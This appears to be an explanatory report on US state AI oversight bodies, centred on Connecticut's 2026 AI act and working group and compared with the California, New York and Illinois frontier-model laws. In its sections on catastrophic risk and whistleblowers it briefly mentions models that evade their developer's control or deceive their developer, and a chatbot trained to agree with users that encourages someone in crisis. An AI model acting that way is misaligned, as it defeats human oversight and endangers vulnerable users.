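# State AI oversight bodies and proposals for a federal AI regulator: what they cover, what powers they have, and what they leave out

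## What an AI oversight body is and what it might oversee

In the United States, an AI oversight body is any public body with a legal duty to watch over artificial intelligence. It may be a panel of appointees that meets for half a year and writes a report, or an office that can fine a company for each day it fails to file a required form. States have set up most of the existing bodies. Members of Congress have proposed federal ones, including a supervisor of frontier developers inside the Commerce Department (the FRONTIER Act), but Congress had enacted none of these proposals by early December 2026.

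It helps to look at an AI oversight body's powers and mandate, because its name is a poor guide to what it does. The mandate consists of the subjects the law assigns to the body and the tasks it must perform.

### The powers, from mild to severe

1. To study and recommend. Connecticut's AI working group owes a legislative committee a report by February 1, 2027, under the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), and then dissolves.
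2. To receive information. AI developers must report serious incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, under the statute archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).
3. To make rules. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* authorizes a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services to adopt regulations for AI developers.
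4. To inspect or test. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the US Commerce Department, has agreements with five companies to test their models before release, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a Washington think tank's comparison of AI laws.
5. To fine. The New York office may charge a large developer $1,000 for each day that a required disclosure is missing.
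6. To license. A draft federal bill would license the private organizations that audit AI developers, as described in Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).
7. To halt a system. On June 12, 2026 the federal government used an export control directive to block non-US citizens from two models of the AI company Anthropic, according to CSIS.

These powers are listed in order of severity, but a body can hold a severe power without the milder ones. For example, California's attorney general can sue a developer for up to $1 million per violation of that act but writes no rules under it. The June directive was based on export law.

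Under a full licensing system, permission would depend on whether the regulator judged a model dangerous. OpenAI openly advocated such licenses in 2023, according to CSIS, but no state has adopted them. From January 1, 2027, New York will require large developers to have a current disclosure statement on file before they develop, deploy or operate one of the most powerful models in the state. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and a developer that files it and pays its share of the office's costs may go ahead. The provision does not let the office refuse a model for being dangerous.

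A state proposal for the power to halt AI models also failed. California's S.B. 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, contained a "kill switch" provision for fully shutting down a model that exceeded certain risk thresholds. CSIS found no similar provision in the newer bills from California, Illinois, Michigan and New York.

### Who holds them

An advisory body has only the first power on the list. The Texas Legislature created an Artificial Intelligence Council in 2025 and barred it from issuing rules or guidance "binding for any entity" and from overriding a state agency. Yet the Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis*, a summary of the same legislation, states that the council's purpose is to "support innovation and oversee compliance". The statute determines the council's powers, and under it the council cannot compel anyone to do anything. It is sensible to assume that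 an "AI oversight committee" is also advisory until its statute shows otherwise.

A policy office also studies and recommends, but it sits within an executive department and has some discretion of its own. Utah's is the clearest example. The office researches how people in Utah use AI, proposes changes to state law, and runs a supervised "sandbox" in which companies test new products under agreed conditions, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* page. For the sandbox, the Utah Legislature gave the office the power to enter regulatory mitigation agreements with companies that apply. This power matters to companies, though it relaxes rules rather than adding them.

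An enforcer acts against those who break a law the legislature has written. For most state AI laws, the enforcer is the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer. In Connecticut, a company that breaks the state's chatbot or hiring rules commits an unfair or deceptive trade practice, and only the attorney general enforces those rules. Such an enforcer usually acts after a violation, and the AI provisions do not require the attorney general to monitor any company continuously.

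A regulator makes binding rules, checks whether companies follow them and imposes consequences when they do not. Among the bodies in state laws on advanced AI, New York's office comes closest to this definition, but it shares enforcement with the attorney general. The office levies daily fines for missing disclosures, while the attorney general must go to court for the larger penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. California's Office of Emergency Services fits the definition much less closely. It reviews incident reports and may pass them on, but it can write regulations only to accept a federal reporting rule in place of the state's own. The legislature also set no safety standards for it to apply. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis that the bill "simply requires developers to explain" whether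 and how they manage catastrophic risks.

### AI in use and AI in development

Oversight bodies also differ in what they oversee, mainly in whether they cover the use of AI on people or the development of the most capable models.

Use covers employers that screen applicants with a scoring tool, banks that let software decide on loans, and companies that offer chatbots to teenagers. The harm falls on particular people, who may be able to complain, and officials can look for it in the results once the system is running. The duties tend to fall on the deployer, the business or agency that uses the system. Under the Connecticut act, for example, an employer that uses a scoring tool from October 2027 must tell applicants before the decision what the tool is for, which kinds of personal data it analyzes and where the data came from.

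Oversight of development addresses what a model can do, regardless of who uses it or whether anyone does. The model might help someone make a weapon or carry out a cyberattack, or it might escape its developer's control. Someone might also steal its weights, which would let them run the model themselves. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts to determine what a model does. Some of these dangers exist before the model has any customers, so California requires large developers to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models. The duties fall on the developer, which also holds most of the evidence.

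The line between risks from models and problems of use is partly a legislative choice. CSIS found that all the American frontier bills it compared cover weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes committed with little human control, and that most also cover loss of control over the model. The European Union's rules for models also cover large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, which American states mostly treat as problems of use, if they address them at all.

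### Which models, and which risks

State laws on AI development apply to "frontier models", usually defined as general-purpose models whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations. An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, and the total includes later rounds of training on the same model. Ten thousand chips, each performing a million billion operations a second, would take just under four months to reach that threshold. The heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

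The threshold measures the computation used to train a model. Legislators use it as a rough stand-in for danger because a company can calculate it in advance. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations falls below the threshold however capable it is, and the California legislature conceded in the act that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk. The threshold will also cover more models as computing gets cheaper. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* put the number of models above the threshold at a handful, and cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. California has told its Department of Technology to review the definition every year.

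"Catastrophic risk" is narrower than it sounds. In the California and New York acts it means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
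- carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information readily available elsewhere and lawful federal government activity. A fall in share prices does not count as damage. Illinois adopted a virtually identical definition, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Connecticut's version omits the item on evading control.

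The definition therefore excludes most harms that arise from using AI. It doesn't cover a hiring tool that wrongly rejects 100,000 people, because nobody is killed. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice to thousands of users, one at a time, may injure far more than 50 people, but not in a single incident or in any of the listed ways. The draft federal bill would drop the single-incident condition, as the Future of Privacy Forum points out, but it keeps the concept broadly the same.

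Every state body is subject to preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Where Congress validly overrides a state rule, nobody can enforce it. California's act does not apply where federal law preempts it. The act also overrides city and county rules adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

### How a gap can arise

When someone complains that nobody oversees a given risk, the complaint can mean several things, and each calls for a different repair.

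A subject may lie outside an oversight body's mandate even where a law appears to cover it. California and New York require developers to report theft of model weights as a critical safety incident, but only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. If a spy copies the weights and no one is hurt, the developer does not have to report the theft as such an incident. Closing a gap like this requires amending the law.

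An oversight body may also lack the power to act on a subject within its mandate. If California's Office of Emergency Services receives a report that a model has escaped its developer's control and killed someone, it can alert the governor, the legislature and the federal government. The act doesn't authorize it to inspect the company, test the model or order it offline, though emergency powers might exist under other laws.

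Finally, an oversight body may have legal power but lack the staff or access to use it. Illinois is the first state to require large developers to undergo a yearly outside audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits start in 2028, which leaves about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed also limits officials' access. The auditor sees the developer's unredacted material, but state officials get a report from which the developer may remove trade secrets and security details. New York has addressed funding by billing large developers for the cost of running its office.

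### A hard case: the companion chatbot

If one company trains a model above the 10^26 threshold and another uses it to build a companion app, a chatbot that remembers its users and acts as a friend, is this a matter of use or of development?

Connecticut regulates the chatbot app as a use of AI. From January 1, 2027, the app's operator must have a protocol for detecting users who are clearly at risk of suicide or self-harm and referring them to help, and must take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from claiming to be human. For users under 18, it must also guard against romantic exchanges and manipulative techniques that prolong a conversation. The act exempts a company that supplies the model to the extent that it does not alone determine the use, the interface or the setting in which people encounter the chatbot, which in this example exempts the developer.

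Suppose the chatbot encourages a user in crisis and the user dies. The operator may have broken Connecticut's rules, and the attorney general can sue. The frontier laws do not treat this as a catastrophic risk, because one death is below their threshold of more than 50 and the chatbot did none of the things they list. If the problem began with the developer, for example because training had made the model inclined to agree with whatever people told it, neither set of rules covers that training decision and no oversight body has it in its mandate. A court might still hold the developer liable under general law.

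If another user got expert-level help with a biological weapon through the same app, that would be the kind of danger that frontier laws require the developer to assess, even though the conversation took place in another company's product. The operator has no duty under those laws because it did not train the model. If the developer ran the companion app itself, it would have the operator's duties as well as the developer's, and would answer to different officials for each. The distinction between use and development therefore still holds, but it applies to duties and harms rather than products, so a single chatbot can fall on both sides.

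Connecticut's companion provisions also give no one the power to test a chatbot before launch. The operator must post its safety protocol online, but checking whether the protocol works would require test conversations and some clinical judgment, and the provisions assign no staff to do this work.

Preemption could depend on the same distinction. The draft federal bill would suspend, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but not laws on how companies offer and use them. The Future of Privacy Forum expects a law about how companies offer chatbots to the public to survive more easily than one that forces changes to a model's training or design before release. Connecticut's rules are mostly about how companies offer chatbots. But an operator that must prevent certain outputs may have to change the model itself if filters on the app are not enough,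 and a company could then argue that the rules regulate development and should be suspended.

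## Connecticut's AI committees: members, tasks and limits

Connecticut makes its AI policy mainly through the General Law Committee, a standing committee of the legislature that writes the bills. The legislature also set up a temporary working group on AI in 2023 and another in 2026. None of these bodies can give a company orders, but the committee can write a bill that would bind companies if both chambers passed it and the governor signed it.

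### The General Law Committee

This committee includes both senators and representatives. Its chairs in 2026 were Senator James Maroney and Representative Roland Lemar, both Democrats. Twenty of its members voted for the governor's AI bill that year, according to the vote list in FastDemocracy's *An Act Addressing Innovations in and the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). State law refers to it as the committee "having cognizance of matters relating to consumer protection", so AI is only part of its work.

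In practice, the committee handles legislation on AI rather than monitoring what AI companies do, although a news article in the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026) called it the committee that "oversees AI".

The committee has more control over legislation in even-numbered years, when the session is short and individual lawmakers may introduce only bills on budgets, revenue and finance. The Connecticut Hospital Association's *Weekly Update* (2026) explains that a joint committee has to introduce any bill on other policy. A senator who wanted to regulate chatbots in 2026 therefore needed a committee to take up the idea. The governor had another route because his AI bill carried out budget recommendations, but the bill still went to the General Law Committee for a vote.

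The work of Connecticut's consumer protection committee evidently extends to frontier AI models. WSHU's *CT lawmakers consider AI regulation, online safety bills* (2026) reported that the online safety bill the committee introduced in 2026, Senate Bill 5, ranged from AI subscriptions and chatbots to definitions of "catastrophic risks" in AI development. The enacted version, Public Act 26-15, protects employees of frontier developers who report such risks.

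The committee gets technical advice from the Connecticut Academy of Science and Engineering (CASE), whose mission includes giving the state expert guidance. At the committee's request, CASE prepared *An Initial Overview of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a briefing on how small businesses in Connecticut perceived AI. Both CASE and small business feature prominently in the 2026 working group.

### The 2023 working group

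Public Act 23-16 created the first group. Legislative leaders and the governor appointed its members, who included representatives of AI developers, academics in technology and public policy, and members of CASE, according to Recording Law's *Connecticut AI Laws and Regulation (2026)* (2026), a legal reference page. The group had to develop an AI bill of rights, a list of protections for people affected by AI. It also had to recommend best practices for the state government's use of AI and for regulating the private sector. These tasks mostly concern AI in use.

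The group was not permanent, although Recording Law calls it that. It recommended that the state create a permanent committee. Three years on, the state was still studying the idea, and the 2026 act requires a new temporary group to make recommendations about a permanent AI advisory council.

### Who sits on the 2026 group

The Connecticut General Assembly set out the group's membership in section 18 of Public Act 26-15. It has 16 voting members and 13 nonvoting ones. The appointing officials had until July 31, 2026 to choose the voting members, as follows. (A ranking member is the senior member of a committee from the minority party.)

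| Who appoints | Voting seats | Who must fill them |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker of the House | 1 | A representative of industries developing AI |
| President pro tempore of the Senate | 1 | A representative of industries using AI |
| House and Senate majority leaders | 2 | One academic in technology and technology policy, one in government and public policy |
| House and Senate minority leaders | 2 | Representatives of industry associations, one for AI developers and one for AI users |
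| Chairs of the General Law Committee | 2 | No particular background |
| Ranking members of the General Law Committee | 2 | Representatives of the AI industry or a related one |
| Chairs of the labor committee | 2 | Representatives of labor organizations |
| Ranking members of the labor committee | 2 | Representatives of small businesses |
| Governor | 2 | Members of CASE |

Eight of the 16 seats must go to business, including two for small businesses. All six of the minority party's appointments are to these business seats. Labor has two seats. Consumer groups, parents' organizations and AI safety researchers have no reserved seats, though an academic or one of the two members without a prescribed background could come from any of these fields. Every voting member needs experience or qualifications in AI, automated systems, government policy or a related field, so someone could qualify without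 ever having examined an AI model.

The voting rules make the balance of seats matter more. The group needs at least half of its voting members, or eight people, for a quorum, and a majority of those present decides. Five votes can therefore carry a recommendation, and the business members could hold a valid vote with no one else present. They may well disagree among themselves, though. The group has to advise on who should pay when an AI agent (software that carries out tasks on its own) makes an expensive mistake, and a company that sells agents and a shop that buys one have opposite interests on that question.

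The nonvoting members are mostly officials, and many of them may send a designee:

- the chairs of the General Law and labor committees, four legislators in all;
- the attorney general, the comptroller and the treasurer;
- the Commissioner of Administrative Services and the state's Chief Data Officer;
- the executive directors of the Freedom of Information Commission and of the Commission on Women, Children, Seniors, Equity and Opportunity;
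- the Chief Court Administrator;
- the executive director of CASE.

The list omits the Commissioner of Consumer Protection, even though the commissioner's department will run the state's pilot program for independent verification organizations (IVOs), the private bodies that assess AI models. It also includes no official for emergency management or public health.

The act makes the two chairs of the General Law Committee and the executive director of CASE the group's chairs, but gives none of them a vote. In practice, the third chair is Vince Wilczynski, whom the Connecticut Senate Democrats' press release *Connecticut's AI Working Group Holds Inaugural Meeting* (2026) identifies as a co-chair of the academy. The chairs still have influence because they schedule the first meeting and the General Law Committee's administrative staff serve as the group's staff.

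### What the group must study

The act gives the group ten numbered tasks, here in shortened form:

1. Recommend best practices for AI in state services and state jobs, and for checking agencies' plans against them.
2. Recommend ways to help small businesses adopt AI, including AI agents, and to divide liability for what the agents do.
3. Develop proposals for a technology court, which would hear disputes about AI, data privacy and other technology.
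4. Propose laws on the use of general-purpose AI models, and a law requiring social media platforms to signal when they are showing AI-made content.
5. Review other states' AI laws and bills, then propose legislation.
6. Plan outreach and workforce training for people without high-speed internet.
7. Evaluate testbeds against the misuse of AI, risk assessments, ways of evaluating AI, resources for state oversight, and the laws that create IVOs.
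8. Review the protection of trade secrets under state law.
9. Make recommendations about a permanent AI advisory council and its members.
10. Make any other recommendations on AI that it considers appropriate.

None of the ten tasks mentions frontier models or catastrophic risk. Tasks 1 and 6 concern state services, work and training, and another concerns small businesses. None of the ten mentions schools, although other parts of the same act deal with teaching about AI.

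Task 4 comes closest to covering frontier models, because almost all of them are general-purpose models. But it concerns laws on the *use* of such models, and the act's definition excludes a model used for development, prototyping and research before it goes on the market. If a developer keeps its most capable model in-house for a year and uses it to help build the next one, task 4 doesn't cover the first model during that year, although California's reporting rule on internal use would.

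Task 7 partly covers the same subjects, since a testbed for preventing misuse could, for instance, examine whether a model helps people make weapons. But "misuse" implies a person doing something wrong, so the word doesn't fit well when a model evades its developer's control. The general items on evaluation and state oversight are broad enough to include that problem if the members choose.

The legislature did not require the group to study frontier risk, but tasks 5 and 10 leave it free to do so. Anyone reviewing other states' AI laws will come across the frontier acts of California, New York and Illinois, and the group could propose a Connecticut version. However, the group has other tasks to finish in a few months.

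### What the group cannot do

The group is advisory, and the act gives it no power to summon witnesses, demand a company's records or test a model. It therefore depends on what its members know and what others choose to tell it. Section 18 provides no money for hiring experts.

The group must send its findings and recommendations to the General Law Committee by February 1, 2027, but the act does not require the committee to hold a hearing on them, reply to them or turn any of them into a bill.

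The schedule is also tight. The group had to meet by August 31, 2026, which left it five months for its ten tasks. It ends on February 1 or on the day it submits its report, whichever is later. After that, no member has a duty to follow up.

This timing limits what the working group can say about IVOs. The group must evaluate the laws under which states create them, but Connecticut's own pilot program doesn't start until July 1, 2027, five months after the report is due. Members can study other states' laws and judge whether the pilot looks well designed, but they won't be able to judge whether it worked. The Department of Consumer Protection must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, long after the working group should have disbanded.

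### Which of the proposed bodies survived

Senate Bill 5 originally included more institutions. The summary by the bill-tracking service BillTrack50 (2026) lists an Artificial Intelligence Policy Office under a director, an Artificial Intelligence Learning Laboratory Program and a Connecticut Technology Advisory Board, as well as the working group. The bill that the committee introduced was 97 pages long. The enacted act is 74 pages long and omits the policy office, its director, the learning laboratory and the advisory board.

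This mistake is easy to make because BillTrack50 shows the old summary next to the date the bill became law, May 27, 2026. The boards' names add to the confusion. The Connecticut *Data Analysis* Technology Advisory Board, which the act mentions, is an existing body that holds a public hearing on the state's data plan and suggests revisions. It has no new role in overseeing AI companies.

Instead of a permanent office or board, the legislature kept a more modest provision for the working group to advise on whether to create a permanent council. The act also requires the Commissioner of Economic and Community Development to plan a regulatory sandbox, like the one Utah already has, and to recommend any necessary legislation by January 1, 2028.

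The act kept the liaisons from CASE. Each of four legislative leaders may ask the academy to designate a fellow as a liaison, according to a bill analysis from the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). The fellow connects that leader with the academy, the attorney general's office and the Department of Economic and Community Development. Liaisons receive no state pay and are not state employees. The leaders do not have to request liaisons, so there may not be any.

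The liaisons' tasks mostly concern economic development. They are to evaluate how businesses adopt AI and find skilled workers, plan a high-performance computing service for businesses and researchers, and consider a research collaboration among health care providers. They are also to plan a computer model to simulate the effects of public policies, and a program to bring university research to market.

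One of the liaisons' tasks is much closer to oversight. It covers testbeds against misuse, risk assessments, evaluation strategies and resources for state oversight, which are four of the five items in the working group's task 7, in almost the same words. The liaisons' joint report is due on January 1, 2027, a month before the working group's. The liaisons could do the technical groundwork for the group if the two coordinate, and CASE's seats on the group should make that easier. But under the act, the liaisons' report goes to two legislative committees, not to the group.

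The General Law Committee will receive another study at the same time. The Institute for Municipal and Regional Policy at the University of Connecticut must report by January 1, 2027 on how AI affects the state's workforce, including entry-level jobs, and on ways to track layoffs. It must also develop a strategy in response. The act orders no comparable study of frontier models.

Connecticut may also get an "AI Innovation/Safety Institute". The *2026 Legislative Update* (2026) from CCIC, an association of independent colleges, lists state funding to support the institute but does not describe its mandate or powers, adding only "more details to follow". The name suggests work on safety, but it is too early to count the institute as an oversight body.

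### What the group has done so far

The group first met on August 31, 2026, the last day the act allowed. Voting and nonvoting members heard presentations on the current state of AI in Connecticut. They also agreed to review the state's existing AI laws using a method they called "start, stop, continue", according to the Connecticut Senate Democrats. Members are to identify new actions the state should start, existing approaches it should stop because they no longer work, and efforts it should continue because they are working.

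This is a reasonable way to organize a review, but much of the law is too new to be reviewed this way. For example, the rules in Public Act 26-15 on companion chatbots and hiring tools do not bind companies until 2027. The group cannot yet observe whether an employer's notice helps applicants, because no employer has had to send one. It has more evidence about older measures, such as the AI disclosures that the state added to its data privacy law in 2025.

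The chairs described the purpose of the first meeting in broad terms. Maroney wants Connecticut to lead in "responsible AI development", and Lemar spoke of asking the right questions and exploring what is possible. The Senate Democrats' press release about the meeting does not mention frontier models or catastrophic risk, but it is short, so the omission is weak evidence about what the members discussed.

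CT-N, the state's public affairs network, recorded the group's second meeting on September 14 (*Artificial Intelligence (AI) Working Group September 14th Meeting*, 2026). Its coverage schedule, which can change without notice, listed another meeting for November 9 (CT-N, 2026). The network then posted a recording from November 16 (*Artificial Intelligence (AI) Working Group November 16th Meeting*, 2026), so the group may have met on both days or moved the meeting by a week. Its report was due 11 weeks after November 16.

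### How a recommendation becomes law

Senate Bill 5 shows what a recommendation from the group would have to go through. The bill was introduced on February 4, 2026, according to BillTrack50. A week later the General Law Committee voted to have legislation on online safety drafted, and the legislature's nonpartisan staff began writing it (Savino, 2026, *Lawmakers considering rules for chatbots, facial recognition technology*, NBC Connecticut). The committee heard public testimony on March 4 and reported a rewritten bill to the Senate on April 2, with the formal verdict that it "ought to pass". The bill moved from the Senate to the House on April 21, and the governor signed it into law on May 27, 112 days after its introduction.

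A proposal can be narrowed or dropped at each of these steps. The General Law Committee itself introduced a bill that included the AI Policy Office, but Connecticut still has no such office. A recommendation from an outside group is in a weaker position because a legislator or the committee must first decide to put it into a bill. Before the 2026 session, CT Mirror described the legislature's record on passing AI measures as mixed. The Senate majority leader, Bob Duff, told the outlet there was "definitely a debate over how strong our AI laws should be".

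The limit on bills from individual lawmakers, which applied in the last session because it was a short one, does not apply in 2027. A legislator who likes one of the working group's ideas can therefore introduce it without first persuading the committee to do so. Connecticut also elected its General Assembly and governor in November 2026, so the committee that receives the report may not have the same members as the one that asked for it. The General Law Committee's chairs automatically lead the working group, so a change of chairs in January would also change the group's leadership within weeks of its deadline.

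If a bill based on a recommendation from the February report moved as fast as Senate Bill 5 did, the governor could sign it in late May 2027. Companies might not have to comply until later. The 2026 act, for instance, gave social media platforms until January 2028 to comply with its rules on feeds for minors.

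## Connecticut's 2026 AI law: what it requires and who enforces it

Public Act 26-15, which created the working group, mostly places duties on companies. It covers chatbots, hiring software, AI-made images and social media. One of its 39 sections covers frontier developers. That section protects employees who report catastrophic risks but does not require developers to tell the state anything about their models.

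### Two failed bills and a deal

A comprehensive AI bill failed in Connecticut in 2024, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Connecticut SB 5 AI Regulation 2026* (2026). The Senate passed another, Senate Bill 2, in 2025 after a last-minute deal. CT Mirror (2026) reported that Governor Ned Lamont, who worried that too much regulation would hurt businesses and hamper innovation, then threatened a veto, and the House declined to vote on the bill.

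In 2026 Governor Lamont reached an agreement with Senator James Maroney, the lead author of Senate Bill 5. Legislators added the governor's proposals on chatbots, minors' social media use and a regulatory sandbox, so a veto would have blocked his measures too. The Senate passed the bill 32 to 4 and the House 131 to 17. Some members still doubted a state could do much about the internet, and Representative Bill Buckbee said the effort to protect children "feels more like theater".

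The 2026 bill was also less ambitious in design. The Future of Privacy Forum's explainer *SB 5 in Five* (2026) describes it as a collection of targeted duties instead of a single framework for all high-risk AI.

### Duties on companies that sell or use AI

Since October 1, 2026, a company that sells an AI product by subscription may not charge a Connecticut consumer until it has disclosed the key terms and the consumer has accepted them, both in writing. The disclosure must describe any limits the company may impose, such as a cap on daily messages, and state whether the company may later remove or degrade features. At renewal, the disclosure need only cover new or changed limits and powers. The Connecticut General Assembly defined an AI product so broadly that, read literally, these rules cover a streaming service that uses AI to recommend films.

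The rules on AI-made media began on the same day. They apply to companies whose image, audio or video generators are open to consumers and have more than one million users a month. These companies must add provenance data, which is information stored in a file about where the content came from and how it was changed. The data must let consumers assess whether the company's system made or materially altered the content, and it must be hard to remove. Companies need only do what is "commercially and technically reasonable", and the rules do not cover AI-written text. California also requires such companies to offer a free tool for detecting AI content, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026).

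Employers that notify the state of a plant closing or mass layoff under federal law must disclose whether the layoffs are related to AI "or another technological change". Unless the Labor Department's form has a separate question about AI, an employer could answer yes because of other technology, such as a new packing machine. The provision should give the state better data, but it does not restrict layoffs or set a penalty of its own.

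The rules for AI companions start on January 1, 2027. Besides the protocol for users at risk of suicide, operators must detect signs of imminent physical violence and keep the chatbot from encouraging it. Their detection methods must be "evidence-based", a term the act does not define, as FPF points out. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must either display a permanent notice or repeat the disclosure during long conversations, at least hourly for minors and every three hours for adults. Operators must also give minors and their parents tools to manage screen time.

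The extra protections for minors apply when the operator knows or has reason to believe a user is under 18, but the companion rules do not require an age check. The rules also exclude many chatbots, including customer service bots not marketed as companions and video game characters that can talk only about the game.

The main duties for hiring software start on October 1, 2027. They apply when a tool's output "meaningfully alters" a decision such as hiring, promotion or dismissal, but not when an employer uses the tool for scheduling or monitoring productivity. The tool's developer must give the employer the information it needs for its notices to applicants and workers. The enacted text does not require the employer to test the tool for bias or explain why it rejected someone, although a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) lists a duty to give rejected applicants the main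 reasons.

The act gives employers a different reason to test for bias. Since October 2026, an employer accused of discrimination cannot defend itself by saying that software made or shaped the decision. The court or the state's human rights commission may consider whether the employer tested, how good and recent the tests were, and what it did about the results.

The regulatory sandbox is still a plan, and work on it begins in July 2027. The state must explore sharing the program with other states. The stated purpose is a competitive business environment.

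### Enforcement by the attorney general

Violating most of these duties is an unfair or deceptive trade practice. Under the state's unfair trade practices law, courts can impose civil penalties of up to $5,000 for a willful violation and up to $25,000 for violating a restraining order, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2026). That law normally also lets the Commissioner of Consumer Protection investigate complaints and lets individuals sue for damages, but Public Act 26-15 makes the attorney general the only enforcer for most of the AI duties.

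| Duty | Start date | Can individuals sue for a violation? |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription terms | October 1, 2026 | No |
| Provenance data | October 1, 2026 | No |
| Layoff disclosures | October 1, 2026 | Act is silent |
| Frontier developers' duties to employees | October 1, 2026 (anonymous channel by January 1, 2027) | Act is silent |
| AI companions, all users | January 1, 2027 | No |
| AI companions, minors | January 1, 2027 | Unclear |
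| Hiring and employment software | October 1, 2027 | No |
| Social media feeds for minors | January 1, 2028 | Yes, under the unfair trade practices law |

A job applicant who never receives the required notice can therefore complain to the attorney general but cannot sue over it. If the office is busy with other cases, the employer may face no consequence. The applicant could still bring a discrimination complaint if there were grounds for one.

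It is unclear whether the rules protecting minors from AI companions allow private suits. The legislature made the attorney general the sole enforcer but left out the language it used elsewhere in the act to bar such suits. Davis Wright Tremaine first describes the rules as open to private suits and later says the attorney general has exclusive authority over them. The word "solely" seems to be better evidence of the legislature's intent than the omission, but a court may have to decide. The social media section has no such word, and FPF reads it as allowing private suits.

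Only the hiring rules have a cure period, which gives a company time to fix a violation before the state sues. For violations up to December 31, 2027, the attorney general may send a notice and give the company 60 days to comply. The main hiring duties start in October 2027, so the cure period covers only their first three months. The attorney general may skip the notice and sue at once.

According to the Connecticut Office of Fiscal Analysis' *OFA Fiscal Note* (2026), the attorney general's office needs seven more employees for this work: three lawyers, two information technology analysts, a program manager and a paralegal. They would cost an estimated $628,075 in the first full year, plus benefits. They would cover everything from subscription notices to frontier developers, and the note provides no money to hire them. The act also requires the attorney general to appoint a technology fellow,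 within available funds, to help the office learn about AI.

### Section 2: frontier developers

Section 2 of the act applies to frontier developers, meaning companies doing business in Connecticut that train, have begun to train or intend to train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The $500 million revenue threshold for a "large" frontier developer includes its affiliates' revenue.

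The section protects reports about "catastrophic risk", a term defined much as it is in the California and New York acts. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model either giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or engaging, without meaningful human oversight, in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The risk can arise while a developer is building, storing or using a model, so an unreleased model can pose a catastrophic risk. The definition excludes risks from combining a model with other software if the model did not materially increase the risk.

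The definition is narrower still because a "cyberattack" requires both unauthorized access and damage to the integrity or availability of data or a system. A model that breaks into a network and only copies files has therefore not carried out a cyberattack, though it may have committed the equivalent of theft. In this section, the legislature defined the developer and the broader term "foundation model" but not "frontier model", which presumably means a model above the 10^26 threshold.

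#### Who is protected, and from what

The law gives its strongest protection to "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address certain dangers: catastrophic risks, theft of or tampering with model weights that causes injury or property damage, loss of control that causes injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. A data center technician who discovers a dangerous model is not a covered employee, because handling such risks is not part of the technician's job.

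The law bars frontier developers from having a policy or contract that lets managers punish a covered employee for reporting an issue. The protection applies only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the developer has done something that poses a "specific and substantial danger" to the public because of a catastrophic risk. Read strictly, the section covers only policies and contracts, so a company might argue that firing one person without any such policy does not violate it. FPF reads the section more broadly, as a ban on retaliation itself.

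The law also bars frontier developers from having policies that allow punishing any employee for activity that Connecticut's general whistleblower statute already protects. That statute, as published on FindLaw, covers reporting a suspected violation of law to a public body and taking part in a public body's investigation. A punished employee can sue for reinstatement and back pay, but usually has only 90 days to do so. According to *The Current State of Whistleblower Protections in Connecticut*, a note by the law firm Pullman & Comley, an employee who complains only to a manager has to rely on court-made law. In 1980 the state's highest court let a worker sue after he was fired for telling his company that it was violating food labeling rules.

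#### The anonymous channel

By January 1, 2027, each large frontier developer must have a reasonable internal process through which covered employees can report such dangers anonymously. To use it, an employee needs only a good-faith belief in the report, a lower standard than the "reasonable cause" required for protection from retaliation. Anonymity therefore matters most to employees who are sincerely worried but have weak evidence, because they may not be protected from retaliation.

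The developer must give the employee reasonable updates on its investigation and on what it has done in response. It must share the reports and updates with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the developer must not share the report or any updates on it with that person.

Every frontier developer, large or not, must also tell covered employees about their rights. It can do this either by putting up workplace posters and notifying new hires and remote workers, or by giving employees a written notice each year that they acknowledge.

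The attorney general can sue for up to $1,000 per violation. For a company just above the $500 million threshold, that is 0.0002% of annual revenue. A court order is the more serious sanction because it can require the company to change its policies and stays in force during an appeal. If the state wins, it can also recover its costs, including expert witness fees.

### What section 2 omits

Morrison Foerster and FPF both note that Connecticut adopted much of the vocabulary of the California and New York frontier laws without their main duties on developers. The text of the act bears this out:

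- Section 2 does not require a published safety framework, meaning a document that explains how the developer manages catastrophic risk. It does not require a report when the developer releases a new model, either. By contrast, section 38 requires a state agency that buys an AI system to post an impact assessment online at least 60 days before using it.
- Developers have no duty to report incidents to the state, even if a model has escaped their control and killed someone. The section does not name any state office to receive such reports.
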